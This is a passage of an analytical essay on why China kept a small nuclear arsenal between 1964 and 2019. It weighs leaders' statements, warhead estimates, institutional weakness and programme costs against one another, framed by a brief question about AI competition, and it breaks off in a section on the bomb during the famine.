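# Why China kept a small nuclear arsenal from 1964 to 2019: chosen restraint or lack of means

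## What did China build between 1964 and 2019, and what needs explaining?

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nor, in the far western region of Xinjiang. It was the fifth country to test one, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. For the next 55 years China kept a few hundred warheads at most, while the two superpowers built tens of thousands each. Scholars disagree about why. Some think China's leaders decided a small force was enough. Others point to poverty and scarce plutonium, to an army in which nobody was qualified to argue for more weapons, or to leaders who saw little chance of the kind of war that would require them.

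Whether China chose to keep its arsenal small or lacked the means to expand it bears on what it might do if Western developers slowed their work on artificial intelligence (AI). A country that could match its rivals but chooses not to is a different kind of competitor from one that stops because it has run out of money or material.

### The size of the arsenal

China does not publish the number of its warheads, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros 2010) estimates that China had about 75 warheads a decade after its first test and as many as 151 in 1985, when the British and French arsenals were each roughly twice that size. Estimates for 2019 range from the low 200s to about 290.

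In the table below, the American figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures and the higher Chinese figures for 1975 and 1985 come from the Atomic Archive website's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The Russian figure for 2019 comes from *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads* (2019) by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group that tracks nuclear forces.

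| Year | China, lower estimate | China, higher estimate | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | 180 | 27,519 | 19,235 |
| 1985 | 151 | 222 | 23,368 | 38,582 |
| 2019 | low 200s | 290 | 3,805 | 4,330 |

Even on the higher estimate of China's stockpile, the American stockpile in 1985 was more than 100 times as large, and the Soviet one more than 170 times. By 2019 these ratios had fallen to between 13 and 20. China had added a few dozen warheads, but the ratios fell mainly because the United States and Russia had got rid of most of theirs.

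China's total warhead production was also small. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that China had built about 610 warheads since 1964, out of more than 125,000 worldwide. Britain and France had each built around 1,250, so China looks restrained compared with them as well as with the superpowers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018) noted that after half a century of work, China's arsenal was still smaller than the American one had been in 1950.

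China's arsenal grew most slowly from 1985 to 2005. The Atomic Archive series lists 222 warheads in 1985, 234 in 1995 and 235 in 2005, a gain of 13 while the economy grew several times over. The estimates may be this steady partly because estimators had little new evidence, but nobody has found signs of a large build-up in those years. Growth then picked up, and in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) put the total at about 600 by July 2026.

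### The weapons

For most of this period the weapons were also poor. China's bombers, mostly H-6s, could reach only the Russian Far East and Japan. They were parked in the open and seldom went on alert, and their crews trained so little that Fravel and Medeiros doubt most of the bombers would have reached their targets.

The missiles carry the initials DF, for Dongfeng or "East Wind". *China's Evolving Nuclear Deterrent* (Heginbotham, Chase and colleagues, 2017) gives their history. The DF-2 entered service in 1966 with a range of about 1,000 kilometres. Crews had to fuel it shortly before launch because its liquid fuel could not stay in the tanks, and American analysts in 1974 called it "an obsolescent and cumbersome missile system". The DF-3 followed in 1971, with a range of about 3,000 kilometres and fuel that could be stored on board. The DF-4, with a range of about 5,400 kilometres,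 entered service in 1975 according to American estimates at the time, or in 1980 according to a later estimate. Before the 1980s China had only tens of DF-3s and DF-4s combined. It kept most of its missiles in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and prepare them before firing.

China's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the DF-5, became operational in 1981. It could hit any part of the continental United States, but China reportedly had only four of them in the early 1990s and about twenty some years later. They sat in fixed silos, and fuelling them was slow and dangerous. China's only missile submarine in those decades, the Xia, had trouble with its missile and never made a deterrent patrol, a voyage with nuclear missiles ready to fire in retaliation. China took so long to build good missiles partly because of technology.

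Communications were no better, because the military relied mainly on radio links that an attack could knock out. It had no medium- or long-range air defences around its launch sites and air bases, and no early warning of incoming missiles. China did not have a national network to detect nuclear explosions on its soil until the late 1980s, more than twenty years after its first test.

From the mid-1990s the force improved much faster than it grew. Heginbotham and colleagues counted roughly 100 nuclear-capable missile systems in 1996, nearly all of them liquid-fuelled and few able to move far. By 2016 China had more than 200, of which about 100 could reach some part of the United States. These included the DF-31 and DF-31A, which are solid-fuelled ICBMs carried on trucks, and a version of the DF-5 with several warheads that can each hit a separate target (MIRVs). New submarines were also entering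 service. Kile and Kristensen noted in *Chinese nuclear forces*, their survey of the force in 2019, that China still appeared to store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. This practice makes sense for a country that does not plan to fire at short notice.

### How outsiders count a secret arsenal

Estimators start with fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) that sustains a nuclear explosion, because the amount a country has made limits how many warheads it can build. Kristensen (2011) applied this method to China in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*. After its tests, China had about 1.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium left, in theory enough for 450 to 600 warheads at three or four kilograms each. Countries keep some material in reserve, so the true number should be lower. Estimators then count the missiles and aircraft that could carry nuclear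 weapons, leaving out the many Chinese missiles that carry conventional explosives, and add an allowance for spares. Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads for nearly 180 missiles and aircraft.

Declassified American estimates from the 1990s provide one check. They put the stockpile at 200 to 250 warheads, according to *China's Nuclear Stockpile, Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) by the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis. Chinese experts have also occasionally hinted at the stockpile's size. Lewis (2005) collected statements that China had the smallest arsenal of the five recognised nuclear powers, which would have put it below Britain's, and took them as support for a figure between 100 and 200.

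Estimates differ partly because people count different things. In 2020 the Pentagon published its first figure, an "operational" stockpile in the low 200s as of late 2019. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had estimated 290 warheads for the same date. *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (FAS, 2020) explains most of the gap. The 290 included warheads for new ICBMs not yet in service, for two submarines still being fitted out, and for bombers without an active nuclear role. Without these, FAS would have counted about 215. The two figures therefore probably describe the same arsenal, but FAS could not account for the difference if the Pentagon meant every warhead China had produced.

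The gap between 75 and 180 in the mid-1970s probably has a similar explanation. Fravel and Medeiros mention "tens of gravity bombs" on top of their 75 warheads, and elsewhere say that China may have made as many as 130 such bombs in total. Their lower series seems to include only, or almost only, missile warheads.

Estimators have also had to correct their figures, usually downwards. An older year-by-year series, preserved in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, gives 425 Chinese warheads for 1985, nearly double the later figure of 222. A 1984 brief by the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave 150 to 160 warheads in its text and 360 in a table, then projected as many as 818 by 1994. That growth did not happen, and in 1999 the agency started again from an estimate of 140 to 157. Forecasts of Chinese growth were too high for decades, which is a reason for caution when old intelligence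 estimates are cited as evidence of what China intended.

The most famous overestimate came in 2011, when Phillip Karber of Georgetown University suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 warheads in a vast network of military tunnels. The tunnels exist, but Kristensen calculated that this many warheads would have needed 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, at least five times what China had. Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, looked for the source of the figures. According to Lewis's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), published on Arms Control Wonk, Karber had relied on Chinese blog posts, which went back to an anonymous message on an internet discussion board in 1995. That message was based on another user's summary of a Hong Kong magazine article, which had apparently copied the numbers, with small changes, from a 1986 American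 article. Kulacki searched libraries in Hong Kong and California and reached the same conclusion in *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011). In 2012 the general in command of American nuclear forces also rejected the idea that China had hundreds or thousands of extra warheads.

Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher who had once worked in China's nuclear weapons establishment, offered a better reading of the tunnels. In *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, Zhang argued that they protect a force of a few hundred weapons from attack. A 2011 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found it quite believable that a country as worried as China would dig 3,000 miles of tunnel for a small arsenal. If so, the tunnels are evidence that Chinese planners did care about losing their weapons and chose to hide them before choosing to build more.

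The size of China's arsenal remains uncertain by about a factor of two. This makes the pace of growth in any one decade unclear, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap with the superpowers.

### Terms of deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish the attacker. A first strike is an opening attack, often aimed at destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that remain. Survivability is the chance that weapons remain usable after an enemy strikes first.

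In 1964 China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This policy of no first use makes survivability matter more, because a country that promises not to strike first can threaten only with the weapons that would survive an attack.

A country can improve the odds that some of its missiles survive an attack by protecting them better as well as by building more. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each missile, and each attempt is independent. With four missiles, the number of DF-5s China had in the early 1990s, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. With twenty it is 88 per cent. But if hiding or moving the missiles cuts the attacker's chance against each to 50 per cent, four missiles give a 94 per cent chance that at least one survives. In a real attack the attempts would not be independent, because losing a headquarters or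 a radio network could prevent every missile from being launched, and China's communications were weak.

Strategists distinguish three ways of deciding how much is enough:

- Minimum deterrence is threatening the least damage needed to prevent an attack, with the fewest weapons possible.
- Assured retaliation is deterring attack with a small force, enough of which survives a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return.
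- Limited deterrence is having enough varied weapons to fight back at each level of a nuclear war, so that the enemy cannot win at any of them. It goes well beyond retaliation against cities and takes a larger and more diverse arsenal.

Most scholars have classified China's nuclear strategy as minimum deterrence, but Fravel and Medeiros prefer the term assured retaliation. Under assured retaliation, the number of warheads a country needs depends on how many the enemy can destroy or shoot down, so a government could keep the same doctrine for fifty years and still come to need a much larger force.

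### The puzzle

Fravel and Medeiros start from the fact that for three decades China had a nuclear force that a first strike might have destroyed, while facing two far stronger nuclear powers. The Soviet Union built up its forces on the Chinese border in the mid-1960s and openly threatened China's nuclear facilities in the summer of 1969. Theories of international politics that treat survival as a state's first aim would predict that China would hurry to make its deterrent credible, but it never tried to match either rival, even in part.

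China also did not make up for its weak forces with elaborate plans. The Second Artillery, the branch of its military that ran the nuclear missiles, began basic work on how to use them only in the mid-1980s, whereas American and Soviet planners wrote detailed doctrines for fighting a nuclear war.

The arsenal's small size and its vulnerability may need separate explanations. A leader content with twenty missiles still has good reason to want them to survive an attack. Britain and France also had small arsenals, but both had missile submarines at sea by the early 1970s, which made their weapons harder to destroy. So even if China's leaders thought a few weapons were enough, that belief would not explain the silos, the slow fuelling or the submarine that stayed near port.

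The small size of China's arsenal does not by itself show that its leaders believed in small arsenals, since poverty, weak institutions or a low fear of war would have produced one too. Fravel and Medeiros criticise Lewis's earlier work for inferring leaders' beliefs from the arsenal. They turn instead to what leaders said and wrote, but warn that such sources are scarce.

### Four explanations and what would count against them

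- On the Choice explanation, China's leaders thought a small force was enough and would have stopped there even with more means. Plans for a much larger force that industry failed to deliver would count against it. So would rapid growth as soon as China could afford it, with no new threat to account for the change.
- On the Means explanation, money, fissile material or technology kept the force small, and leaders made a virtue of it. Idle capacity would count against this: plutonium that stayed in store, reactors that China closed while they still worked, or an arsenal that remained small after the country grew rich.
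- On the Organisational explanation, no body in China had the expertise or standing to argue for a larger force. It would be in trouble if trained nuclear planners had the ear of the leadership for many years and the arsenal still did not grow, or if such planners asked for more early on and the leaders refused.
- On the Threat explanation, the size of the force followed leaders' judgment of who the main enemy was and how likely war was. An arsenal that hardly changed when the main enemy changed, or when war looked close, would count against it. Missiles take a decade or more to develop, so a response to a threat should appear in orders and programmes well before it appears in the stockpile.

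More than one of these explanations can be true. Fravel and Medeiros attribute the small arsenal to both leaders' beliefs and weak military institutions. The importance of each explanation may also have changed over the years, with scarcity mattering more in 1970 than in 2010.

### Timeline

- 1960: The Soviet Union withdraws the technical advisers who had been helping China's nuclear programme.
- 1964: China tests its first nuclear weapon and pledges no first use.
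- 1966: The DF-2 enters service and China creates the Second Artillery. Mao Zedong launches the Cultural Revolution, a political upheaval that lasts until 1976.
- 1967: China tests its first thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb.
- 1969: The Soviet Union threatens China's nuclear facilities.
- 1971: The DF-3 enters service.
- 1978: China begins economic reform under Deng Xiaoping.
- 1981: The DF-5 becomes operational.
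- 1996: China carries out the last of its 45 nuclear tests and signs the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.
- 2006: China deploys the DF-31, its first ICBM on a mobile launcher.
- 2015: China shows a DF-5 with MIRVs in public, and at the end of the year renames the Second Artillery the Rocket Force.

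## What did China's leaders think was enough, and who could disagree?

The Choice explanation is a claim about what China's leaders believed, so judging it depends heavily on what they said and to whom. Fravel and Medeiros gathered most of the evidence from speeches, memoirs and official chronologies, most of which the Communist Party published after 1985. They trace the small arsenal partly to the beliefs of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, and partly to a military that for two decades after the first test lacked both the experts and the freedom to develop its own nuclear strategy.

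### What the leaders said

The Peking University scholar Niu (2024), in *中国核战略思想起源初探(1945—1955)*, traces Chinese leaders' ideas about nuclear weapons back to August 1945, nearly ten years before they decided to build any. Niu argues that many of those ideas had a lasting influence on later strategy. In 1950, during the Korean War, Mao wrote that China had no atomic bombs and could only let the United States strike if it chose to use its own. In April 1956 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China needed the bomb if it did not want other countries to bully it, and that the way to get one was to hold down military and administrative spending and build up the economy first (*Talk by Mao Zedong at an Enlarged Meeting*, 1956, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

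China's leaders were already thinking of a small force in the late 1950s. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, quotes Premier Zhou Enlai as saying in 1957 that it "should not be large". In 1958 Mao told the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, that he had heard a country without the bomb did not count, and said, "Fine, we should build a few."

In February of that year Mao also told the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, that four hydrogen bombs would probably destroy West Germany completely and that only a few would be needed to destroy Britain (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Conversation of Mao Zedong with Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin (Excerpt)*, 1958). This is a weak guide to how many bombs he thought would deter the United States or the Soviet Union, because West Germany and Britain were small and crowded and the conversation was about disarmament.

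Fravel and Medeiros date Mao's next important statement to 1960, but the same words appear in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation from [Mao Zedong's] Audience with Foreign Guests Who Visited China* (1964), dated 22 August 1964, eight weeks before the first test. Mao told his guests that China might in future produce a small number of atomic bombs, but did not intend to use them and wanted them as a defensive weapon. The guests had just attended a world conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs, so they were likely to welcome this.

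In January 1965, three months after the test, Mao talked for four hours with Edgar Snow, an American journalist who had known him since the 1930s. Fravel and Medeiros quote a Chinese text from Mao's collected works in which he asked "What would we do with so many?" and said a few would be fine. In Snow's slightly different account, *Interview with Mao*, Mao thought large numbers of bombs useless because probably no country dared to use them, and a few would be enough "for scientific experiments". He did not mention retaliation. Snow took no notes and reconstructed the conversation afterwards with someone who had been present and kept a written record. A Chinese version, Snow (1965), in *[Mao Zedong's] Conversation with American Journalist [Edgar] Snow*, has "two or three" bombs where the English has "a few". But it was translated from Snow's article as carried by a Japanese newspaper, so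 it can't be used to check what Mao said.

In 1967, Mao reportedly said, "When I have six atomic bombs, no one can bomb my cities." This is his most striking remark, but it also has the weakest source. It comes third-hand from the memoirs of the American president Richard Nixon, and Mao supposedly said it to the French writer André Malraux.

Zhou spoke to a more expert audience in 1970, at a planning meeting of the commission in charge of defence science. He said that China did not intend to intimidate anyone and so did not need many nuclear weapons, but that it still had to have "a certain number of a certain quality and a certain variety".

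Deng gave two rather different accounts in 1975. He told the prime minister of Guyana that China was building a few nuclear weapons because other countries had them, and that the weapons had no other function. Later that year he told officials from China's missile-building ministry that the country must have some deterrent force, adding, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." In 1978, as work on the DF-5 continued, he set the guideline for strategic weapons as "few but capable". He also gave Chile's foreign minister something close to a rule for when to stop: "When we have the power to counterattack, we won't continue to develop them."

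In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister the following year, turned this into a programme of work to secure "a certain power to strike back". He wanted missiles that worked, that could survive a surprise attack, and that crews could prepare for launch more quickly, while accuracy could wait. He did not judge whether China had enough by comparing numbers with the enemy. Deng told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that China's few weapons were there to show the superpowers that if they tried to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation".

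By 1986 Zhang Aiping thought China had reached that point. He told the Central Military Commission that China's weapons were few and poor compared with those of other countries, but that "we still have achieved the power to strike back". Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had helped run the weapons programme from its early days, published his memoirs the same year. He wrote that China had needed the bomb to have "the minimum means of counterattacking" after a surprise nuclear attack. This has become a famous summary of Chinese policy, but Fravel and Medeiros could not find it in either Nie's official military writings or the official chronology of his life. In his memoirs, Nie may have been simplifying decisions made decades earlier.

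Jiang Zemin, who led the Party from 1989 to 2002, took the same view. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, he said China would maintain "a necessary deterrent capability" and concentrate its defence spending on conventional forces.

### Why a few weapons would be enough

None of these leaders explained their reasoning in full, but their remarks form a consistent view. They thought nuclear weapons could deter a nuclear attack and stop a nuclear power from blackmailing China, but could not win a war. Mao concluded after Hiroshima that atomic bombs alone could not decide a war. In 1961 Marshal Ye Jianying warned that terrain, weather and the course of the battle limited when commanders could use nuclear weapons and against which targets. By the mid-1970s Deng thought a future world war might well stay conventional, since neither superpower would find it easy to use nuclear weapons first.

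A country that holds this view does not need nuclear weapons for the battlefield or for destroying enemy missiles in their silos, the two tasks that require the most warheads. It needs only to be able to retaliate, and a few warheads aimed at cities are enough if the enemy's government would find the loss of even a handful of cities unbearable.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues that a small force can deter without certain retaliation, provided the attacker is unsure enough of destroying all of it. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of four missiles, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one survives. China's leaders seem to have thought that such a risk of losing a city would stop an American or Soviet leader, but whether it would is a matter of judgment.

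If this is right, matching a rival's numbers adds nothing. Let R be the number of warheads that must reach their targets to do unacceptable damage, s the share of the force that survives an attack, and p the share of the survivors that get past the enemy's defences. The number of single-warhead missiles a country needs is then, on average:

N = R ÷ (s × p)

Suppose R is 4, Mao's figure for West Germany. If one missile in five survives and every survivor gets through, the country needs 4 ÷ (0.2 × 1) = 20 missiles. It needs no more against an enemy with 25,000 warheads than against one with 5,000, unless the extra warheads help the enemy destroy more missiles on the ground, which lowers s. But if the enemy builds defences that stop half the survivors, the country needs 40 missiles.

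### How much do the statements prove?

The scholar Jeffrey Lewis reached a similar view by a different route, arguing in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007) that China's leaders regard deterrence as fairly easy to achieve with few weapons. Fravel and Medeiros object that he inferred this from the size of the force. They quote a 2008 article in which Lewis wrote that policymakers' decisions "suggest a widespread belief that deterrence is achieved early". If he did infer the belief this way, it would be circular to use it to explain why the arsenal is small.

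Fravel and Medeiros avoid circular reasoning by working from texts. Still, Lewis had good reason to look at decisions, which commit leaders more than words do. But a decision reveals a preference only when there was a real alternative. A leader who turns down a weapon his scientists have already developed gives better evidence of his preferences than one who has nothing to turn down.

The texts are also imperfect evidence, because Mao and Deng made many of the clearest statements to foreigners. Mao spoke to the conference guests and to Snow, and Deng to the leaders of Guyana, Chile and Canada. A government with few weapons has good reason to tell visitors that a few are enough, because this makes its weakness look like a wise choice and avoids alarming them. In *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, treats displays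 of moral superiority as one of four ways to understand Chinese nuclear policy. He finds the evidence of Beijing's thinking inconclusive.

Chinese officials sometimes spoke one way in public and another in private. Deng used the Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, with the missile builders in 1975, but into the 1980s the government declared that it opposed "nuclear deterrence". *Weishe* suggests using overwhelming force to frighten someone into submission, which China accused the superpowers of doing. After an internal debate in the 1980s, officials decided that they could use the term among themselves but would keep opposing deterrence in public. The public position changed only in 1996.

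The internal statements are therefore stronger evidence. Mao in 1958, Zhou in 1970 and Zhang Aiping in 1981 and 1986 described to Chinese officials or officers the same purpose and modest force that Mao and Deng described to foreigners, so it is hard to dismiss the belief as a show for visitors. The Party did choose which speeches to publish, however, and a speech in which Mao demanded a thousand warheads would have had little chance of appearing in his selected works. This objection applies less to Mao's remarks of August 1964. Red Guards in Wuhan printed them in a compilation for internal circulation in 1968, long before Party editors included them in a volume on his diplomacy, so in that case at least, the editors did not invent Mao's restraint after the fact.

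Two of Deng's remarks fit the Choice explanation badly. He told his own missile ministry, which knew best what China could build, that "We are unable to do too much," as we would expect if the Means explanation were right. He may have meant only that China could not match the superpowers. Still, he gave the ministry inability as a reason for keeping the arsenal small, while the reason he gave a foreign prime minister was the weapons' limited function.

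Deng made the other remark in 1981, when he said, "We will have more if they have more." According to the argument in the previous section, a rival's numbers should matter only if they threaten the survival of China's missiles. Deng may have had that in mind, or he may have been making a general point about deterrence, since he added that probably nobody would dare to use the weapons. Either way, he did not treat the size of the force as fixed, and his 1978 guideline also allowed numbers to rise with each generation of weapons.

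The greatest weakness of these statements as evidence is that no leader ever put a number on "a few", which could mean 20 or 500. Fravel and Medeiros found no sign that Mao or Deng had views on what a credible second strike would require, and no discussion of why a small number of warheads would do unacceptable damage. They infer that the leaders set the threshold low from how consistently they spoke of a small force. China had roughly 600 warheads in November 2025, when a government policy paper still described its forces as being at "the minimum level required for national security", as Hui Zhang notes. The statements are good evidence that China's leaders did not want to match the superpowers, but much weaker evidence that they wanted 150 warheads rather than 400.

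### The beggar and the king

Tong Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026) makes the most direct case against the Choice explanation for the Mao years. Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, rejects the idea that China had special insight into how few weapons are enough.

Zhao begins with Mao's habit of belittling the bomb, most famously as a "paper tiger". After Hiroshima, Stalin similarly said that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. Zhao argues that both men belittled the bomb because they led countries without it and did not want the United States to feel emboldened by being the only country to have it. Mao's admirers trace China's small arsenal to his low opinion of the bomb, but Stalin's similar opinion did not lead to a small Soviet arsenal.

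Zhao also thinks Mao did not trust other countries not to use the bomb, and in 1969 Mao had the military prepare for a nuclear war. A leader who expected such a war and could have afforded more weapons would presumably have wanted them. Mao held back because he thought China's new, poor programme could never catch up with the superpowers' huge arsenals. Zhao quotes him as saying there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". China's leaders therefore "reconciled themselves" to a few weapons, without much confidence that these would survive a first strike. On this account, the belief in small numbers came from the lack of means, so it should have faded as China grew richer. Zhao thinks it did, and that the current build-up belatedly gives the military what it had long wanted.

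This is a serious argument. It explains why leaders who thought survival essential accepted missiles that might not survive, which the Choice explanation handles badly. It also fits what Deng admitted to the missile ministry.

The best reply is that Zhao explains why China did not race the superpowers, but not why it stopped where it did. A country that cannot match the superpowers can still choose how many warheads to build. Britain and France could not match them either, but in 1985 each had about twice as many warheads as China. Fravel and Medeiros point out that by the 1970s and 1980s China had developed and deployed the DF-3 and DF-4 missiles. They believe it could have mass-produced both, yet the numbers rose only slowly. Separate evidence is needed to show whether China could have paid for more missiles and supplied enough plutonium for their warheads. If it could have done both, the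 gap with the superpowers is not enough to explain why its arsenal stayed small.

Even a country that keeps its arsenal small because it is poor must believe that a few weapons are useful. If only a large arsenal could deter, a country that could never build one would have wasted its money on six bombs, or on sixty. Mao paid for a small number because he thought they would be of some use. Zhang Aiping called China's missiles a "dog-beating stick", the staff that a beggar carries to scare off rich people's watchdogs. The image implies that China was poor but had the weapons it needed.

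Zhao's account of the Deng years also supports this reply. Under Mao, Chinese planners had thought tactical nuclear weapons, low-yield weapons for the battlefield, necessary to stop a Soviet invasion. Deng and like-minded officials ended the development of two types of tactical warhead. They also decided not to deploy a neutron bomb, which Chinese scientists had developed by 1988. A neutron bomb kills mainly by radiation and would have been useful against Soviet tanks. Zhao reports that these officials thought such weapons made nuclear use too easy, when China needed to concentrate on deterrence. China therefore had, or nearly had, the means to field these weapons, and its leaders chose not to. Fravel and Medeiros are more cautious about the motive and suggest that leaders may have been unwilling to give commanders in the field control of the weapons, though that would still be a choice.

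China's later conduct also fits the rule that Deng gave Chile's foreign minister in 1978. According to Hui Zhang, China's leaders judged their 1980s force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and China then stopped building. The timing of Zhang Aiping's 1986 speech roughly matches this account, and the estimated stockpile hardly grew over the next two decades.

But Deng also kept the military short of money. Zhao writes that the government did not provide enough for the DF-5 to reach the United States reliably, and that in 1985 Deng told the military to be patient. Deng chose to put factories ahead of missiles, but he had to choose because China could not afford both. Zhao's reading is convincing for Mao, because his beliefs and China's poverty both favoured a small force, so his statements cannot show which mattered more. It is less convincing for Deng, who turned down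 weapons that China could have built.

### An army without nuclear strategists

The Organisational explanation starts from the fact that until about 1980 China had no military planners like those who wrote American and Soviet nuclear doctrine.

One reason was the Cultural Revolution, which began less than two years after the first test. The military's academies and research institutes soon ceased to function. The Academy of Military Sciences had about 1,000 staff before the Cultural Revolution, half of them researchers, but by 1969 its authorised strength had fallen to 300. Song Shilun, a former president of the academy, later described military research in those years as paralysed. The academy reopened in 1972 but did little research before the end of 1978. A generation of officers received no formal education in strategy, and the effects lasted well into the 1980s.

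Weapons scientists filled the gap, although political campaigns affected them too. Fravel and Medeiros describe how the leading scientists worked out what Mao's and Deng's general remarks implied for weapons and wrote the results into plans for buying warheads and missiles. Most of the scientists formally belonged to the military, but they worked apart from the officers who would have fought a war. The General Staff had little part in the process. The Second Artillery looked after the missiles but did not decide how many it needed or what they were for.

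This began to change in 1978, when the Second Artillery set up its first research office at headquarters level. Between then and 1980, its officers held their first meetings as an organisation to discuss American and Soviet nuclear forces, the survival of their own missiles, and how the force would operate in a war. The Second Artillery issued its first operating regulations in the early 1980s. By the middle of the decade, more than twenty years after China got the bomb, it had produced *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, probably the Chinese military's first systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons.

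Secrecy and deference made open disagreement difficult. Many Second Artillery officers could not tell their own families what they did. The foreign ministry and the civilian research institutes knew little about nuclear weapons, and the few specialists were scattered across departments that did not share information. The military answered to the Party, and for decades nobody in it questioned what Mao and Deng had said on strategy. Researchers could develop the leaders' ideas but not question whether they were right.

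The best example is *The Science of Military Strategy* (1987), the military's first comprehensive book on strategy since 1949. It considers only one war, a Soviet invasion from the north, and one kind of nuclear operation, a counterstrike after the enemy has used nuclear weapons first. It quotes Deng's words to the Canadian prime minister and reduces nuclear operations to four principles: central control, striking only after the enemy has struck, close protection of the force, and counterstrikes against key points. It says an enemy might use tactical nuclear weapons but barely discusses how China would use its own weapons in reply.

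Within these limits, they asked for smaller and more accurate warheads, and for more bases and mobile missiles so that the enemy could not tell where a launch would come from. They also favoured "appropriately increasing the number of missiles". In one passage they hoped for the ability to launch on warning or under attack, before the enemy had destroyed the missiles. So once the military had people who could study the problem, those people wanted a somewhat larger and much safer force. They did not ask for parity, but it is difficult to know whether they thought it unnecessary or just felt unable to call for it. In the 1990s some Chinese strategists argued for a wider range of nuclear options.

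The Organisational explanation accounts well for the thinness of Chinese doctrine and helps explain why China never turned "a few" into a specific number. To turn Deng's "some retaliation" into a requirement, someone would have had to list targets, estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, and report the shortfall, but nobody had that job. Fravel and Medeiros suggest that the military, having never studied what a credible retaliation would take, may have assumed it could already carry one out.

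It is much less useful for explaining why the leaders themselves never ordered more. According to Zhao, they kept the nuclear programme going through acute economic hardship in the early 1960s, although many officials opposed it. Leaders who could do that did not need a staff paper before ordering twice as many missiles. The scientists who drew up the plans also had access to the leadership and an obvious professional interest in further work.

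Some people with real standing in the system asked for other kinds of nuclear weapon. Hui Zhang reports that after the 1969 border clashes, the military proposed tactical nuclear weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. Zhang Aiping championed the neutron bomb. Scientists spent years working to meet these requests, but Deng and his colleagues had the final say, and China deployed neither weapon.

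## Could China have afforded a larger arsenal?

Deng told his missile builders in 1975 that China was "unable to do too much", but he did not say what it lacked. Money is the obvious possibility, since China was very poor and was trying to build hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and a nuclear submarine at the same time. But the total cost of the programme does not show whether China could have afforded more weapons, because a country can struggle to pay for its first bomb and still build its hundredth fairly cheaply.

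### What the bomb cost

China has never published full accounts for the programme, and outside estimates from the 1960s differ by a factor of ten. The most detailed is in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), an essay by an American army engineer. Barnett listed the operations that a weapons programme needs and estimated the cost of each from its American equivalent. Not counting missiles or aircraft, he put the total at $2.5 billion from 1957 to the first test in October 1964, with spending at about $470 million a year by the end of that period. He also collected other estimates, including $250 million, which one journalist called the most common figure, and at least $1.5 billion, from a research institute in Taiwan.

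Barnett's figure is probably too high in one respect. He assumed that China had added a second, electromagnetic method of enriching uranium because its main enrichment plant at Lanzhou could not have produced enough in time. But *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reports that Lanzhou began making weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. Pricing a foreign programme in dollars is also doubtful in principle. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* warned that the American cost of copying a plant may be a poor measure of the labour and materials another country used to build it.

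Still, Barnett's figures suggest that the bomb took a small share of China's output but a much larger share of its defence budget. He put total output from 1957 to 1964 at about $340 billion, of which the bomb would have taken 0.7 per cent. The American strategist Morton Halperin, whom Barnett quotes, thought China's yearly defence budget was a little over $2.3 billion. If he was right, the programme had cost about a full year's defence spending by 1964, and running it took roughly a fifth of the budget each year.

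Barnett also calculated that the money could have bought fertiliser plants instead. For $2.4 billion, China could have imported 38 plants with a combined output of about 14 million tons a year, the lowest estimate of what its farms needed. China produced about 3.25 million tons of fertiliser in 1964.

The nuclear programme remained a priority after the first test. Zhao reports that it took more than half of China's defence research and development budget between 1965 and 1979. That left little money to divert from other research. But research budgets pay for designs and tests, so this figure does not show how many finished missiles China could have bought.

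Money limited the programme at the start. In April 1956 a Chinese delegation went to Moscow to ask for help with a nuclear industry. At first it did not request an enrichment plant, because of the huge investment and the electricity it would need. The delegates changed their minds during the talks, partly because they remembered reading about a small American plant that had cost about $500 million, which they thought China could afford. After a financial crisis later that year, Beijing considered asking the Soviet Union to enrich the uranium, or postponing the uranium route to the bomb. In March 1957 it decided to keep the plant in its plans but make it much smaller.

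### The bomb during the famine

Under the Party's July 1958 guidelines for developing nuclear weapons, other projects would "have to take second place" (quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*). That year Mao also launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, which led to a famine that killed around 30 million people.

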